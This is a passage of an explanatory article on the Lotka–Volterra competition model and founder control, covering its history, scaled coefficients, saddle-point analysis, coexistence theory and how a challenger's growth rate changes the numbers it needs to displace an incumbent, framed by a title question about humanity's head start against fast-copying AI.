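# Founder control in two-species competition, and whether humanity's head start could protect it from fast-copying AI

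## What does the two-species competition model describe?

The Lotka–Volterra competition model is a pair of equations for two populations that live in the same place and limit each other's growth. Ecologists apply it to species that need the same scarce thing, usually food or space. The definition in *Interspecific Competition*, a teaching page from the mathematical biology institute NIMBioS, includes "anything for which demand is greater than supply".

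The equations and the starting numbers together determine how both populations change over time. In most cases the starting numbers don't affect the long-run outcome, because the same species always takes over or the two always end up coexisting. The exception, which ecologists call founder control, is the case in which either species can exclude the other and the starting numbers determine which one does. Because being there first can protect a population in this case, founder control is relevant to whether humans, who have a long head start, could keep their place against AI systems that copy themselves quickly.

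Symbols numbered 1 refer to the incumbent, the population already established, and those numbered 2 refer to the challenger, which arrives later or starts smaller.

### From one population to two

Take a single population of N individuals with no rival. Its intrinsic growth rate, r, is its growth per individual when nobody else is present: births minus deaths, per head and per unit of time. If r never changed, the population would grow exponentially for ever. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst subtracted a term for crowding, and he chose the square of the population because it was the simplest choice. In modern notation his equation is

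dN/dt = r·N·(1 − N/K)

where dN/dt is the rate at which N changes and K is the carrying capacity, the size at which a population alone stops growing. While N is small the bracket is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. At half of K the population adds individuals fastest, and at K it adds none. The resulting S-shaped curve is the logistic curve.

Different mechanisms can lead to this equation. Lobry (2025), in *Évolution du principe d'exclusion compétitive*, a history of the mathematics of competition, derives it in two ways. In one, microbes in a dish eat a fixed stock of food and turn a constant share of it into new cells, so K is the amount of living matter that the food can make. In the other, food is unlimited but the animals fight whenever they meet, and K is the population size at which deaths from fighting balance births. A good fit to the curve therefore gives little information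 about what limits a population. In 1927 the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted it very closely to the growth of yeast. The probability theorist William Feller replied in 1940 that an arctangent curve described the growth of sunflowers just as well as the logistic did.

To add a rival, it helps to read the bracket as the Russian biologist Georgy Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), did. For him it was the share of "still vacant places" in the environment. A rival fills places too, though one rival need not fill as many as one member of the species itself. The raw competition coefficient α12 is the number of incumbents that one challenger is worth, and α21 is the number of challengers that one incumbent is worth. (The affected species comes first in the subscript.) The two equations are then

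dN1/dt = r1·N1·(1 − (N1 + α12·N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = r2·N2·(1 − (N2 + α21·N1)/K2)

Each population has its own growth rate and carrying capacity. The Macmillan textbook chapter *The theory of competition is an extension of logistic growth models* illustrates the coefficients with rabbits and squirrels that eat the same food. If rabbits are species 1, α12 is 0.5 because one squirrel counts as half a rabbit, and α21 is 2 because one rabbit counts as two squirrels. Forty squirrels therefore crowd the rabbits as much as twenty more rabbits would.

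### Raw and scaled coefficients

Raw coefficients compare single individuals. The outcome depends on how heavily a whole population weighs on its rival, and that depends also on how many individuals the place can hold. Ecologists therefore often measure each population as a fraction of its own carrying capacity, u = N1/K1 for the incumbent and v = N2/K2 for the challenger, so that u = 1 is a full incumbent population. With N2 replaced by K2·v, the challenger's term α12·N2/K1 becomes (α12·K2/K1)·v. The same step for the other species gives

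du/dt = r1·u·(1 − u − a12·v)

dv/dt = r2·v·(1 − v − a21·u)

with the scaled competition coefficients a12 = α12·K2/K1 and a21 = α21·K1/K2.

In this form, "suppresses the other more than it suppresses itself" has an exact meaning. The incumbent population u reduces its own bracket by u and the challenger's by a21 times u. If a21 exceeds one, a full incumbent population, whose own growth is zero, pushes the challenger's growth below zero. Founder control requires each species to be able to do this to the other, so a12 and a21 must both exceed one. This rule holds only for the scaled coefficients, and applying it to the raw ones can give the wrong answer.

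A standard classroom example shows how. Chatterjee and Acharyya (2022), in *Critical Slowing Down along the Separatrix of Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition*, took it from Steven Strogatz's textbook on nonlinear dynamics. Here x is the number of rabbits and y the number of sheep, both in some large unit:

dx/dt = x(3 − x − 2y)

dy/dt = y(2 − x − y)

The rabbits' bracket equals 3·(1 − (x + 2y)/3), so their growth rate and carrying capacity are both 3, and one sheep slows their growth as much as 2 rabbits do. The sheep's bracket equals 2·(1 − (y + x)/2), so their growth rate and carrying capacity are both 2, and one rabbit slows their growth as much as 1 sheep does. The scaled coefficients are 2·2/3 = 4/3 and 1·3/2 = 3/2. Both exceed 1, so founder control holds. Applying the rule to the raw coefficients, 2 and 1, would wrongly suggest that it fails, because the second does not exceed 1.

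When the rabbits are at their capacity of 3, a few sheep have a growth rate per head of 2 − 3 = −1 and die out. When the sheep are at their capacity of 2, a few rabbits have a growth rate per head of 3 − 4 = −1 and also die out. In Chatterjee and Acharyya's simulations, the populations end at either 3 rabbits and no sheep or 2 sheep and no rabbits, depending on their starting numbers.

One sheep has a stronger competitive effect on rabbits than one rabbit has on sheep (2 against 1). Scaling each population by its carrying capacity reverses the order (3/2 for rabbits against 4/3 for sheep), because the land can support more rabbits than sheep.

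Raw coefficients can also wrongly suggest founder control. Suppose both are 1.5, but the place can hold 100 incumbents and only 20 challengers. The scaled coefficients are then a12 = 0.3 and a21 = 7.5, so the incumbent wins from any starting mix, even though each individual harms rivals more than its own kind.

### The four outcomes

The classification depends on whether each species can grow from very small numbers against an established rival, which ecologists call invasion when rare. If the incumbent is at its capacity (u = 1) and the challenger is so scarce that v is nearly zero, the challenger's growth per head is r2·(1 − a21), which is positive when a21 is below one and negative when it is above one. If the challenger is at capacity and the incumbent is scarce, the incumbent's growth per head is r1·(1 − a12). Leaving aside exact ties, the signs of these two rates give four combinations.

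| Outcome | a12 (challenger's effect on incumbent) | a21 (incumbent's effect on challenger) | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent wins | below 1 | above 1 | The challenger disappears from any start |
| Challenger wins | above 1 | below 1 | The incumbent disappears from any start |
| Coexistence | below 1 | below 1 | Both settle at a stable mixture |
| Founder control | above 1 | above 1 | One disappears, and the starting numbers determine which |

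"Any start" means any start with some of both species present. Under founder control, there is also an equilibrium where both species coexist, but it is unstable. A curve through it separates the starts where the incumbent wins from those where the challenger wins.

Textbooks often shorten the condition for coexistence to the claim that competition within species must be stronger than competition between them. Lobry writes this as an inequality between products, which in scaled terms is a12·a21 < 1. This inequality is necessary for coexistence but not sufficient. With a12 = 0.5 and a21 = 1.5, the product is 0.75, yet the challenger cannot invade and the incumbent wins. Similarly, a product above one is necessary for founder control but not sufficient. With a12 = 3 and a21 = 0.5, the challenger wins even though the product is 1.5.

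### Where the idea and the name come from

The biologist Umberto D'Ancona asked the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra for a mathematical explanation of statistics on Adriatic fish catches from the years around the First World War. The theory Volterra published in 1926 dealt mostly with predators and prey, but its shorter English version, *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species* (Volterra 1928), begins with two species that eat the same food. Each individual of species 1 reduces the common food by h1 and each individual of species 2 by h2, so N1 and N2 individuals together reduce it by h1·N1 + h2·N2. Each species' growth rate falls by this amount times γ, a constant for how sensitive that species is to the shortage. Volterra proved that the species with the larger ratio of unhindered growth rate to γ always wins, whatever the starting numbers.

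Volterra could not have found founder control with his equations. His raw coefficients are h2/h1 and h1/h2, whose product is exactly one, and scaling leaves the product unchanged because the carrying capacities cancel. Founder control needs a product above one and coexistence needs a product below one, so his equations exclude both. The coefficients for Macmillan's rabbits and squirrels, 0.5 and 2, also multiply to one. As long as both species draw on one food and each individual takes a fixed amount of it, one species is the better competitor.

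Alfred Lotka, who had reached the predator–prey equations independently, objected to this restriction in *The growth of mixed populations* (1932). He called it narrow and unrealistic, since it amounts to both species eating the same foods in the same proportions. Without the restriction, the model has four equilibria instead of three, and both species may survive at the new one. Lotka thought this fit nature better, since many species share food and live together. The new equilibrium is unstable under founder control, but Lotka was interested in coexistence and, according to Lobry, took the point no further.

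Gause's 1934 book contains the general equations, in which the two coefficients can take any values. The most likely source of the first full statement of the case where the winner depends on starting numbers is Gause and Witt (1935), *Behavior of Mixed Populations and the Problem of Natural Selection*, written with Aleksandr Witt, a Moscow specialist in nonlinear oscillations. This attribution is an inference from the paper's date and Witt's training in classifying equilibria as stable or unstable. Lobry includes the case among the four outcomes in modern textbooks but doesn't credit anyone with it.

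The name "founder control" is much younger. Schreiber (1998), in *On the stabilizing effect of specialist predators on founder-controlled communities*, traces it to Peter Yodzis, whose *Introduction to Theoretical Ecology* appeared in 1989. Yodzis contrasted founder-controlled communities, where the species that establishes itself first keeps the others out, with dominance-controlled ones, where one species in each pair excludes the other. For two species, dominance control covers the first two rows of the table. Schreiber adds that founder-controlled species have roughly equal competitive abilities, but this is loose, because scaled coefficients of 1.1 and 20 also satisfy the condition. His formal definition is stricter and requires that every species, when alone at its carrying capacity, makes the growth rate of every other species negative. Founder control is one kind of priority effect,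 which is any dependence of the final community on which species arrived first or in what numbers.

### What the equations take for granted

The model treats r, K and α as constants that do not change with the weather, with time, or with anything the two species learn or evolve. Verhulst's curve for a single population gave Belgium a limit of 6.6 million people, and he warned that the figure held only if the country's laws and customs did not change much. Belgium now has more than eleven million inhabitants. With two species, a change in either carrying capacity can also change which species wins, because the scaled coefficients depend on both capacities. If the land in the rabbit and sheep example came to hold 4 units of sheep instead of 2, with one rabbit still worth one sheep, a21 would fall from 3/2 to 3/4 and the sheep would win from any start.

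Crombie (1945) tested the equations on insects whose larvae compete. The equations' curves did not always fit his counts well, though he could always predict the outcome from them. But he wrote that the equations' accuracy depends on how constant the coefficients are, and that anyone who wants to draw biological conclusions has to check the assumptions for the particular species and conditions.

In the model, the two populations are perfectly mixed. Every individual is equally likely to meet every other, so the number of encounters between the species is proportional to N1 times N2. Lotka and Volterra reasoned this way about predators and prey, and Lobry traces the idea to the chemists' law of mass action, which describes molecules colliding at random in a well-stirred solution. The equations do not represent location, so a challenger cannot build up its numbers in an area the incumbent rarely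 visits.

The model assumes that populations are large. Volterra stated that he treated population size as a continuous quantity, with births and deaths at every moment, although real animals come in whole numbers and often hatch in seasons. He also ignored differences in age and size among individuals. These simplifications do little harm when a population has thousands of members, but a challenger often starts with only a handful, and then one chance death can matter more than any coefficient in the model.

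The model assumes that each additional rival lowers the other species' growth rate by the same amount, however crowded the place already is. Many real effects level off instead. The biologist Jacques Monod found that the growth rate of bacteria rises with their food supply only up to a ceiling, so losing a given amount of food slows their growth far more when food is scarce than when it is plentiful. Founder control does not depend on effects being proportional to numbers, however. Under Schreiber's definition, growth rates need only fall as any population becomes denser, and they can do so along a curve as well as a straight line.

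## Why do starting numbers decide the winner when competition between species is the stronger?

When both scaled competition coefficients exceed one, there are two stable end states, each with only one species surviving. Starting numbers determine which is reached because the species that is ahead lowers its rival's growth more than its own, and so gets further ahead. The species that is ahead is not always the more numerous one, because what counts as ahead depends on the coefficients.

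### Each species alone is stable

Under founder control, a few challengers that arrive while the incumbent is at capacity have a negative per-head growth rate, r2·(1 − a21). If a21 is 1.5, the rate is −0.5·r2, so the challengers decline at half the rate at which they would grow in an empty place.

For the state to be stable, the incumbent must also return to its capacity after the disturbance. Write its population as 1 + e, where e is a small deviation. Leaving out products of small quantities, the two equations become

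de/dt = −r1·e − r1·a12·v

dv/dt = −r2·(a21 − 1)·v

The second equation doesn't contain e, so v shrinks exponentially whatever the value of e. Once v is negligible, only −r1·e remains in the first equation, so e shrinks too. *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population* (Badali and Zilman, 2019) gives the same two rates, −r1 and r2·(1 − a21), for the state with only species 1. Swapping the species labels gives −r2 and r1·(1 − a12) for the state with only the challenger, which is stable when a12 exceeds one.

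This test needs only the sign of a rare newcomer's growth rate while the resident is at its equilibrium. The *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* count this as an advantage, because the test then doesn't depend on how well the Lotka–Volterra equations describe the rest of the dynamics. But the test covers only vanishingly small groups of newcomers. A large enough group might still win, and finding out how large requires the mixed equilibrium.

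### The saddle point

The two species can both stand still only if both brackets are zero:

u + a12·v = 1

a21·u + v = 1

Putting v = 1 − a21·u into the first equation and solving gives

u* = (a12 − 1)/(a12·a21 − 1)

v* = (a21 − 1)/(a12·a21 − 1)

Under founder control, all the numerators and denominators are positive, so the balance point exists with both species present. The challenger's strength is in the numerator of the incumbent's formula because, if each challenger does more harm, it takes more incumbents and fewer challengers to keep the two sides level.

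The balance at the saddle point doesn't last if the incumbent gains a small amount s and the challenger loses the same amount. The incumbent's bracket falls by s because there are more incumbents, and rises by a12·s because there are fewer challengers. The net change, (a12 − 1)·s, is positive, so the incumbent grows. The challenger's bracket rises by s and falls by a21·s, a net change of −(a21 − 1)·s, so the challenger shrinks. The incumbent's lead therefore widens, and a shift in the other direction gives the challenger the same advantage.

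If both populations are slightly too large, on the other hand, both brackets are negative and both shrink back. This is what makes the point a saddle: it attracts the populations from some directions and repels them in others. Levermore (2022), in *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on population models, works through an example with these equations:

dx/dt = x(16 − 4x − 3y)

dy/dt = y(7 − 3x − y)

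Alone, x settles at 4 and y at 7. In either case, a few newcomers of the other species have a growth rate of −5, so they die out. The saddle point is at x = 1, y = 4. If x and y are both above or both below these values, with y off by twice as much as x, the deviation shrinks at a rate of 10 per unit of time. If one is above and the other below, in the same proportion, the deviation grows at a rate of 2. Almost any disturbance is a mixture of the two, and after a while only the growing part is left.

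In the Lotka–Volterra model, two stable end states always come with an unstable mixture, because the species' zero-growth lines are straight and cross at most once. In other models, a stable mixture can exist alongside the two stable end states. *When rarity has costs* (Schreiber, Yamamichi and Strauss, 2019) models species that do worse when rare, for instance because they waste matings on the wrong species. Neither species could invade when rare, even though each competed five times as strongly with its own kind as with the other. When the penalties for rarity were mild and equal, the two still coexisted stably if neither started too scarce. Tripling one species' penalty removed the coexistence, and the starting mix alone decided the winner. So a failed invasion in both directions is good evidence for founder control if the Lotka–Volterra model is roughly right, but it doesn't rule out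 a stable mixture that neither invader was numerous enough to reach.

### The line that divides the starts

The argument so far covers only starting numbers close to one of the equilibria. If the two species have the same intrinsic growth rate r, a short proof covers all starting numbers.

The proof follows the ratio w = v/u, the challenger's population relative to the incumbent's, with each measured as a fraction of its own carrying capacity. A ratio grows at the difference between the two growth rates per head:

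(1/w)·dw/dt = r·(1 − v − a21·u) − r·(1 − u − a12·v)

The ones cancel, which they would not do with unequal growth rates, and this leaves

(1/w)·dw/dt = r·[(a12 − 1)·v − (a21 − 1)·u]

The square bracket is zero when

v/u = (a21 − 1)/(a12 − 1)

This is the threshold ratio. Populations that start at exactly this ratio keep it, so they move along a straight line through the origin. On this line, each species follows a logistic curve toward its population at the saddle point. Levermore also derives these solutions, and notes that models with equal growth rates don't often arise in practice.

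Above the line, the bracket is positive and w rises. A higher w keeps the bracket positive, so w never turns back. It can't level off while both species survive, because the bracket is zero only on the line. The two species can't both die out, because both grow when both are scarce. So the incumbent must dwindle to nothing, and the challenger then grows to its carrying capacity. Below the line, the same argument holds with the directions reversed and the incumbent wins, so the line is the separatrix.

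If a12 and a21 are equal, the threshold ratio is one, and the species that fills the larger fraction of its own capacity wins. If they differ, the challenger has to be common enough relative to the threshold, so with a12 = 3 and a21 = 1.5 it can start as the rarer species and still win.

Fassoni and Braga (2019), in *Resilience Analysis for Competing Populations*, treated the general case, with a native population as the incumbent and an invader as the challenger. They showed that the populations can't cycle, so every starting point leads to an equilibrium. The starting points that lead to the saddle point form a single curve that runs up from the origin through the saddle and never turns down. More incumbents therefore always mean that more challengers are needed to win. They also proved that raising a12 lowers the curve and raising a21 lifts it, whatever the growth rates. The curve is the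 straight line described above when the growth rates are equal, and it bends when they are not.

An incumbent at capacity has u = 1, so to displace it, a challenger must start above the threshold ratio times its own carrying capacity. That threshold depends on how far each coefficient lies above one. With a21 = 1.01 and a12 = 1.5, a challenger starting at just over 2% of its capacity displaces a full incumbent population. With a21 = 3 and a12 = 1.5, the threshold is 4, so the challenger would have to start with more than four times as many individuals as the place could support. Both cases are founder control, so the term alone doesn't indicate how much protection an incumbent has.

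### Two starts, one on each side

If a12 = 3, a21 = 1.5 and the growth rates are equal, the product of the coefficients is 4.5, and the saddle point is at u* = 2/3.5 = 0.571 and v* = 0.5/3.5 = 0.143. The threshold ratio v*/u* is 0.5/2 = 0.25. If the place can hold 1,000 incumbents or 200 challengers, the threshold against a full population of incumbents is a quarter of the challenger's capacity, or 50 individuals, so 51 challengers would eventually displace all 1,000 incumbents.

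Suppose the incumbent is at capacity and the challenger arrives at either 0.30 or 0.20 of its own capacity. The table shows the solutions of the equations for both cases. One unit of time is 1/r, the time an uncrowded population takes to grow about 2.7-fold.

| Time | Start above the line: incumbent, challenger | Ratio | Start below the line: incumbent, challenger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00, 0.20 | 0.20 |
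| 2 | 0.53, 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.69, 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.38, 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.74, 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.01, 0.84 | 68 | 0.92, 0.02 | 0.02 |

In both cases, both populations fall at first. The challenger must shrink initially, even if it goes on to win, because its per-capita growth rate against a full incumbent is 1 − v − a21, which is negative for any v when a21 exceeds one. At a start of 0.30, it wins because the incumbent loses a larger share of its population in the meantime than the challenger does. The incumbent's per-capita growth rate starts at 1 − 1 − 3·0.30 = −0.90, and the challenger's starts at 1 − 0.30 − 1.5 = −0.80.

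After about two units of time, the challenger that started at 0.30 stops shrinking, because the incumbent has declined enough to leave it room. The challenger then recovers while the incumbent keeps declining. In the other case, the incumbent stops shrinking at about the same time, at roughly 0.69, and climbs back towards its capacity. Someone who counted only the challengers for the first two units would see a decline both times and could easily mistake the first invasion for a failure. The ratio of challengers to incumbents indicates the outcome from the beginning, since it rises when the invasion succeeds and falls when it fails.

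The same threshold applies if both populations start tiny in an empty place. With equal growth rates, they multiply at nearly the same pace, so their ratio hardly changes until crowding sets in. If the incumbent started at 4% of its capacity and the challenger at just over 1% of its own, the challenger would still win.

Fassoni and Braga measure how well protected a species is by the share of starting points from which it survives, counting all starts with each population between zero and its capacity. Here that share is the area below a line of slope 0.25 in a unit square, which is one eighth. If all these starts were equally likely, the incumbent would lose from seven in eight of them. It still holds its place because an established population doesn't begin from a random start.

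### Why outcomes near the line take so long

If the starting numbers are very close to the separatrix, the populations first move along it towards the saddle point. Near the saddle both brackets are almost zero, so both populations barely change. Neither species gains a clear advantage until the small deviation from the separatrix has grown.

With equal growth rates, that deviation grows exponentially at the rate

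r·(a12 − 1)·(a21 − 1)/(a12·a21 − 1)

In the example, the deviation grows at 2/7, or about 0.29, of r, so it doubles every 2.4 units of time. Because the growth is exponential, each tenfold reduction in the starting distance from the line adds about eight units to the wait. A challenger that arrives at 0.251 instead of 0.30 is fifty times closer to the line, and it needs about 23 units to reach the state that the other challenger reaches after 10. For much of that time the two populations stay near 0.57 and 0.14.

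Chatterjee and Acharyya found the same logarithm in their simulations of rabbits and sheep. They held the starting number of sheep at 1.25, above the saddle point at one unit of each species, and moved the starting number of rabbits towards the separatrix from both sides. The populations lingered near the saddle before one of them took over, and the time to reach the final state grew logarithmically as the starting distance from the separatrix shrank. Populations that started below the saddle also lingered, but Chatterjee and Acharyya saw no clear divergence there, which they attributed to the lower region being bounded. The argument from the growing deviation applies whether or not the region is bounded, because populations that start close to the lower part of the separatrix also travel to the saddle first. The lower starts in the simulations may not have been close enough to the separatrix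 for the logarithm to show.

During the delay, both species' numbers hold steady, so they appear in the data to coexist, though they can't. A small addition to either one during this time can decide which wins.

### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

Ecologists often state the condition for founder control in different terms, which come from the coexistence theory of the ecologist Peter Chesson. Chesson separated two questions that the scaled coefficients mix together. One is how strongly the species compete with each other compared with how strongly they compete with themselves. He called the answer niche overlap. The other is how lopsided the competition is, which he expressed as a fitness ratio. In scaled coefficients the two quantities are

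ρ = √(a12·a21) for niche overlap

f = √(a12/a21) for the challenger's fitness relative to the incumbent's

Chesson used niche and fitness differences to study coexistence. Ke and Letten (2018), in *Coexistence theory and the frequency-dependence of priority effects*, applied them to cases where the first species to arrive wins.

Multiplying and dividing the two definitions gives a12 = ρ·f and a21 = ρ/f. Founder control needs both a12 and a21 to exceed one, so f must lie between 1/ρ and ρ, which is possible only if ρ is above one. Coexistence needs both to be below one, so f must lie between ρ and 1/ρ, which is possible only if ρ is below one. In every other case, ties aside, the same species wins whatever the starting numbers. In the worked example, ρ is 2.12 and f is 1.41, which lies between 0.47 and 2.12, so there is founder control.

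The word "overlap" is a little misleading because it suggests a share of something, which could never exceed one. Chesson defines it as a ratio of two strengths of competition, which exceeds one when the species harm each other, on average, more than they harm themselves. The average is the geometric mean, so one strong effect can make up for one weak effect. "Fitness" also has a special sense. Written with raw coefficients, f equals (K2/K1)·√(α12/α21). A species has higher fitness if it has a higher carrying capacity or a stronger effect on its rival, and the growth rates r1 and r2 don't appear in the formula.

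Overlap also determines the direction of the feedback. Schreiber and colleagues write the growth of one species relative to the other as a function of its share of the community. Without penalties for rarity, this relative growth falls as the species becomes more common if overlap is below one, because a common species then mainly limits its own growth. If overlap is exactly one, relative growth doesn't depend on the species' share. Above one, it rises as the species becomes more common, and this feedback drives founder control.

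Ke and Letten illustrate the two regimes by simulating a pair of species with equal growth rates. The challenger's effect on the incumbent is 0.96, and the incumbent's effect on the challenger is 0.80. When each species limits itself with a strength of 1.4, they coexist. When Ke and Letten lowered that strength to 0.64, whichever species started at a density of 1 beat the one that started at 0.2. The threshold ratio of challenger to incumbent in this case is (1.25 − 1)/(1.5 − 1) = 0.5, and the two starting ratios, 0.2 and 5, fall on opposite sides of it.

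Two more values between Ke and Letten's show the transition from coexistence to founder control. Only the strength of self-limitation changes, so f stays at 1.10.

| Self-limitation | a12 | a21 | Niche overlap ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 | Coexistence |
| 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.97 | Challenger wins from any start |
| 0.85 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 1.03 | Challenger wins from any start |
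| 0.64 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.37 | Founder control |

At 0.85 the species already harm each other more than themselves on average, but the incumbent's head start doesn't protect it. With an overlap (ρ) of 1.03, starting numbers decide the winner only if neither species has a fitness advantage above 3%, and the challenger's is 10%. Because ρ² equals a12·a21, this is the earlier rule that a product above one is necessary for founder control but not sufficient. *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects* (Grainger, Letten and colleagues, 2019) reports laboratory trials with nectar yeasts in which more than 90% of pairings met the necessary condition and 41% showed priority effects.

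When overlap is larger, founder control can persist despite a larger fitness advantage. The scaled coefficients mentioned earlier, 20 and 1.1, give an overlap of 4.7, so founder control still occurs at their fitness ratio of 4.3.

As a challenger's fitness advantage grows, the incumbent loses most of its protection well before it loses all of it. If the two species have equal growth rates and an overlap of 2, a challenger of equal fitness can displace an incumbent at carrying capacity only if its starting numbers exceed its own carrying capacity. This threshold falls to a sixth of the challenger's carrying capacity at a fitness ratio of 1.5, and to about 2% at 1.9. At a ratio of 2 it reaches zero, so any number of challengers can win.

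## Does a faster-growing challenger need fewer individuals to win?

It depends on what else changes with faster growth and on how many incumbents there are at the start. If the challenger only lives faster, multiplying faster when there is room and dying faster when there isn't, it needs more individuals than a slower one would to displace a full incumbent population. It needs fewer if both populations start small or if the incumbent has just lost much of its population. If faster growth also lets the place support more challengers, the starting number it must exceed to win falls and can reach zero.

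In the example from the previous section, where a12 = 3 and a21 = 1.5, the saddle point is at u* = 0.571 and v* = 0.143. With equal growth rates, a challenger needs a quarter of its own carrying capacity to displace an incumbent at capacity.

### When the incumbent is at capacity

Raising the challenger's growth rate, r2, while both carrying capacities and both scaled coefficients stay fixed does not move the two stable end states or the saddle point, because r2 multiplies the whole right-hand side of the challenger's equation. It changes only how fast the challenger population grows or declines. A small challenger population among a full incumbent population shrinks at a rate of 0.5·r2, so doubling r2 makes it die out twice as fast.

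Larger groups of challengers have the same problem. At equal growth rates, the challenger that started at 0.30 of its capacity won because it initially shrank more slowly than the incumbent. If r2 is twice r1, the challenger initially shrinks at a per-capita rate of 1.60·r1, compared with 0.90·r1 for the incumbent, so it falls behind and dies out.

Fassoni and Braga proved the general rule that the threshold start rises with r2/r1 when the incumbent starts above its saddle value u*, and falls when the incumbent starts below u*. (Their theorem as printed swaps the two directions, but their proof and discussion have them right.) A lemma that Bian (2025), in *Adaptive dynamics of nonlocal competition models with heterogeneous resources*, collects from earlier work helps explain why. With the incumbent on the horizontal axis and the challenger on the vertical, the separatrix bends upward if the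 challenger grows faster and downward if it grows more slowly. The separatrix always passes through the origin and the saddle point, so if it bends upward, it must lie below the straight line through those points until it reaches the saddle, and above the line beyond it.

Neither paper gives thresholds for this example, so the ones below come from solving the equations numerically. Each is a fraction of the challenger's carrying capacity.

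| r2/r1 | Incumbent starts at 100% of capacity | Incumbent starts at 50% | Incumbent starts at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.07 | practically zero |

If a habitat can hold 200 challengers, a challenger that grows as fast as the incumbent must start with more than 50 individuals to beat a full incumbent population. That threshold rises to about 72 if the challenger grows twice as fast, and to more than 400 if it grows ten times as fast. Once the challenger grows a little over six times as fast, the threshold exceeds 200, so even a full population of challengers introduced all at once would lose.

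The two extremes have a simple explanation, which assumes that the faster population adjusts almost at once while the slower one stands still. Suppose the challenger is very slow. Its numbers barely move while the incumbent settles at the level the challengers leave open to it, u = 1 − 3v. At that level the challenger's bracket is

1 − v − 1.5·(1 − 3v) = 3.5v − 0.5

which is positive when v exceeds 1/7, or 0.143. The incumbent reaches the same level wherever it starts, so the threshold is about 0.143 against a large or a small incumbent population alike.

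If the challenger is very fast, the incumbent stays near u = 1 while the challenger's numbers adjust. The challenger's equilibrium would then be 1 − 1.5, which is below zero, so its numbers collapse before the incumbent has lost much. A bigger release does more damage during the collapse, but only a little more, because challengers far above their own capacity also kill each other off quickly. At high ratios, each increase of one in r2/r1 raises the threshold by roughly 20%, so the threshold grows without limit.

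Fassoni and Braga prove both limits and conclude that no number of challengers can displace an abundant incumbent that reproduces on a much slower time scale. This is exact only in the limit. If the challenger grows ten times as fast as the incumbent, a starting population of 2.1 times the challenger's carrying capacity is still enough to win. They also approximate the separatrix as v = v*·(u/u*)^(r2/r1), which is exact at equal growth rates but too inaccurate to use when the rates differ greatly. At a ratio of ten, it puts the threshold against an incumbent at carrying capacity at 38 times the challenger's capacity instead of 2.1.

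Their explanation is that crowding within each species adds to the pressure from the rival, and that a population can ease this extra burden by reproducing more slowly. That is true in these equations, but only because r also multiplies the crowding terms. If r2 doubles while K2 and a21 stay fixed, each incumbent does twice as much harm to a challenger's growth rate as before. This may fairly describe an organism whose whole life runs faster, but not one that produces more offspring and is no more sensitive to crowding than it was.

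### When both populations start small

While both species are scarce, neither feels any crowding, and each grows exponentially at its own rate. The incumbent follows u = u0·e^(r1·t) and the challenger v = v0·e^(r2·t), where u0 and v0 are the starting numbers. Raising u to the power r2/r1 gives it the same exponential as v, so the quantity v/u^(r2/r1) doesn't change until crowding sets in. Populations on the separatrix share a single value of this quantity near the origin. There the separatrix follows

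v = C·u^(r2/r1)

where C is a constant that depends on the coefficients and the ratio of the growth rates. The argument needs only the equations, and Fassoni and Braga's approximation has the same form. For a challenger that grows twice as fast as the incumbent, solving the equations numerically gives a C of about 0.66.

The power affects the threshold more than the constant does. If the incumbent starts with a tenth as many individuals, the threshold falls tenfold at equal growth rates and a hundredfold when the challenger grows twice as fast. Suppose 40 incumbents settle in an empty place that can hold 1,000 of them or 200 challengers. At equal growth rates, the challenger needs just over 2 individuals to win. If it grows twice as fast, the threshold is a fifth of an individual, so one is enough, provided it doesn't die by accident before reproducing.

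The same calculation can measure a head start in time. Suppose each species starts at 0.1% of its own capacity and the incumbent arrives first. At equal growth rates, the challenger still wins if it arrives no more than 1.4 time units later, where one unit is 1/r1. A challenger that grows twice as fast can still win if it arrives up to 3.7 units later, when the incumbent has multiplied about fortyfold. After that, the incumbent occupies too much of the habitat for this challenger to win. A still faster challenger can arrive later and win, but only before the incumbent reaches u*.

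### When the incumbent has lost numbers

An established incumbent can also be small because something has just reduced its population. Faster growth then raises the challenger's threshold if the incumbent is left above u* = 0.571 and lowers it if the incumbent is left below. At exactly 0.571, the threshold is 0.143 whatever the growth rates, because every separatrix passes through the saddle point.

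The argument for very fast challengers shows why the switch happens there. When the incumbent is below two thirds of its capacity, there is room for some challengers, and a very fast challenger fills it almost at once, reaching v = 1 − 1.5u. The incumbent's bracket becomes

1 − u − 3·(1 − 1.5u) = 3.5u − 2

which is negative when u is below 4/7, or 0.571. The incumbent therefore goes on shrinking, however few challengers there were to begin with. Just above 0.571 it recovers, although by then the challengers have filled all the room available to them.

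With a tenfold difference in growth rates, the threshold is 0.58 of the challenger's capacity when the incumbent is at 75%, 0.07 when it is at 50%, and about 0.002 when it is at 30%. At equal rates, the thresholds fall much more gradually, from 0.19 to 0.125 to 0.075.

Without a challenger, an incumbent at 30% would take about 1.1 units of time to grow back to 57%. In that time, a rare challenger with the same intrinsic growth rate multiplies only about 1.5-fold, because the remaining incumbents hold it back. A challenger with ten times that rate multiplies more than fiftyfold. The challenger's growth rate therefore largely determines how small a group can grow large enough to win before the incumbent recovers.

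Because of this switch, a single figure for protection can mislead. Fassoni and Braga's measure, the share of starting points from which the incumbent survives, is one eighth at equal rates. Against a very fast challenger it rises to three sevenths, because the incumbent survives whenever it starts above 0.571 and hardly ever when it starts below. By this measure the incumbent is better protected against the very fast challenger, but after a severe loss it survives only if almost no challengers are present.

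### When faster growth raises the carrying capacity

So far the challenger's carrying capacity has stayed the same while its growth rate rose. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to write the equations without carrying capacities:

dN1/dt = N1·(r1 − A11·N1 − A12·N2)

dN2/dt = N2·(r2 − A21·N1 − A22·N2)

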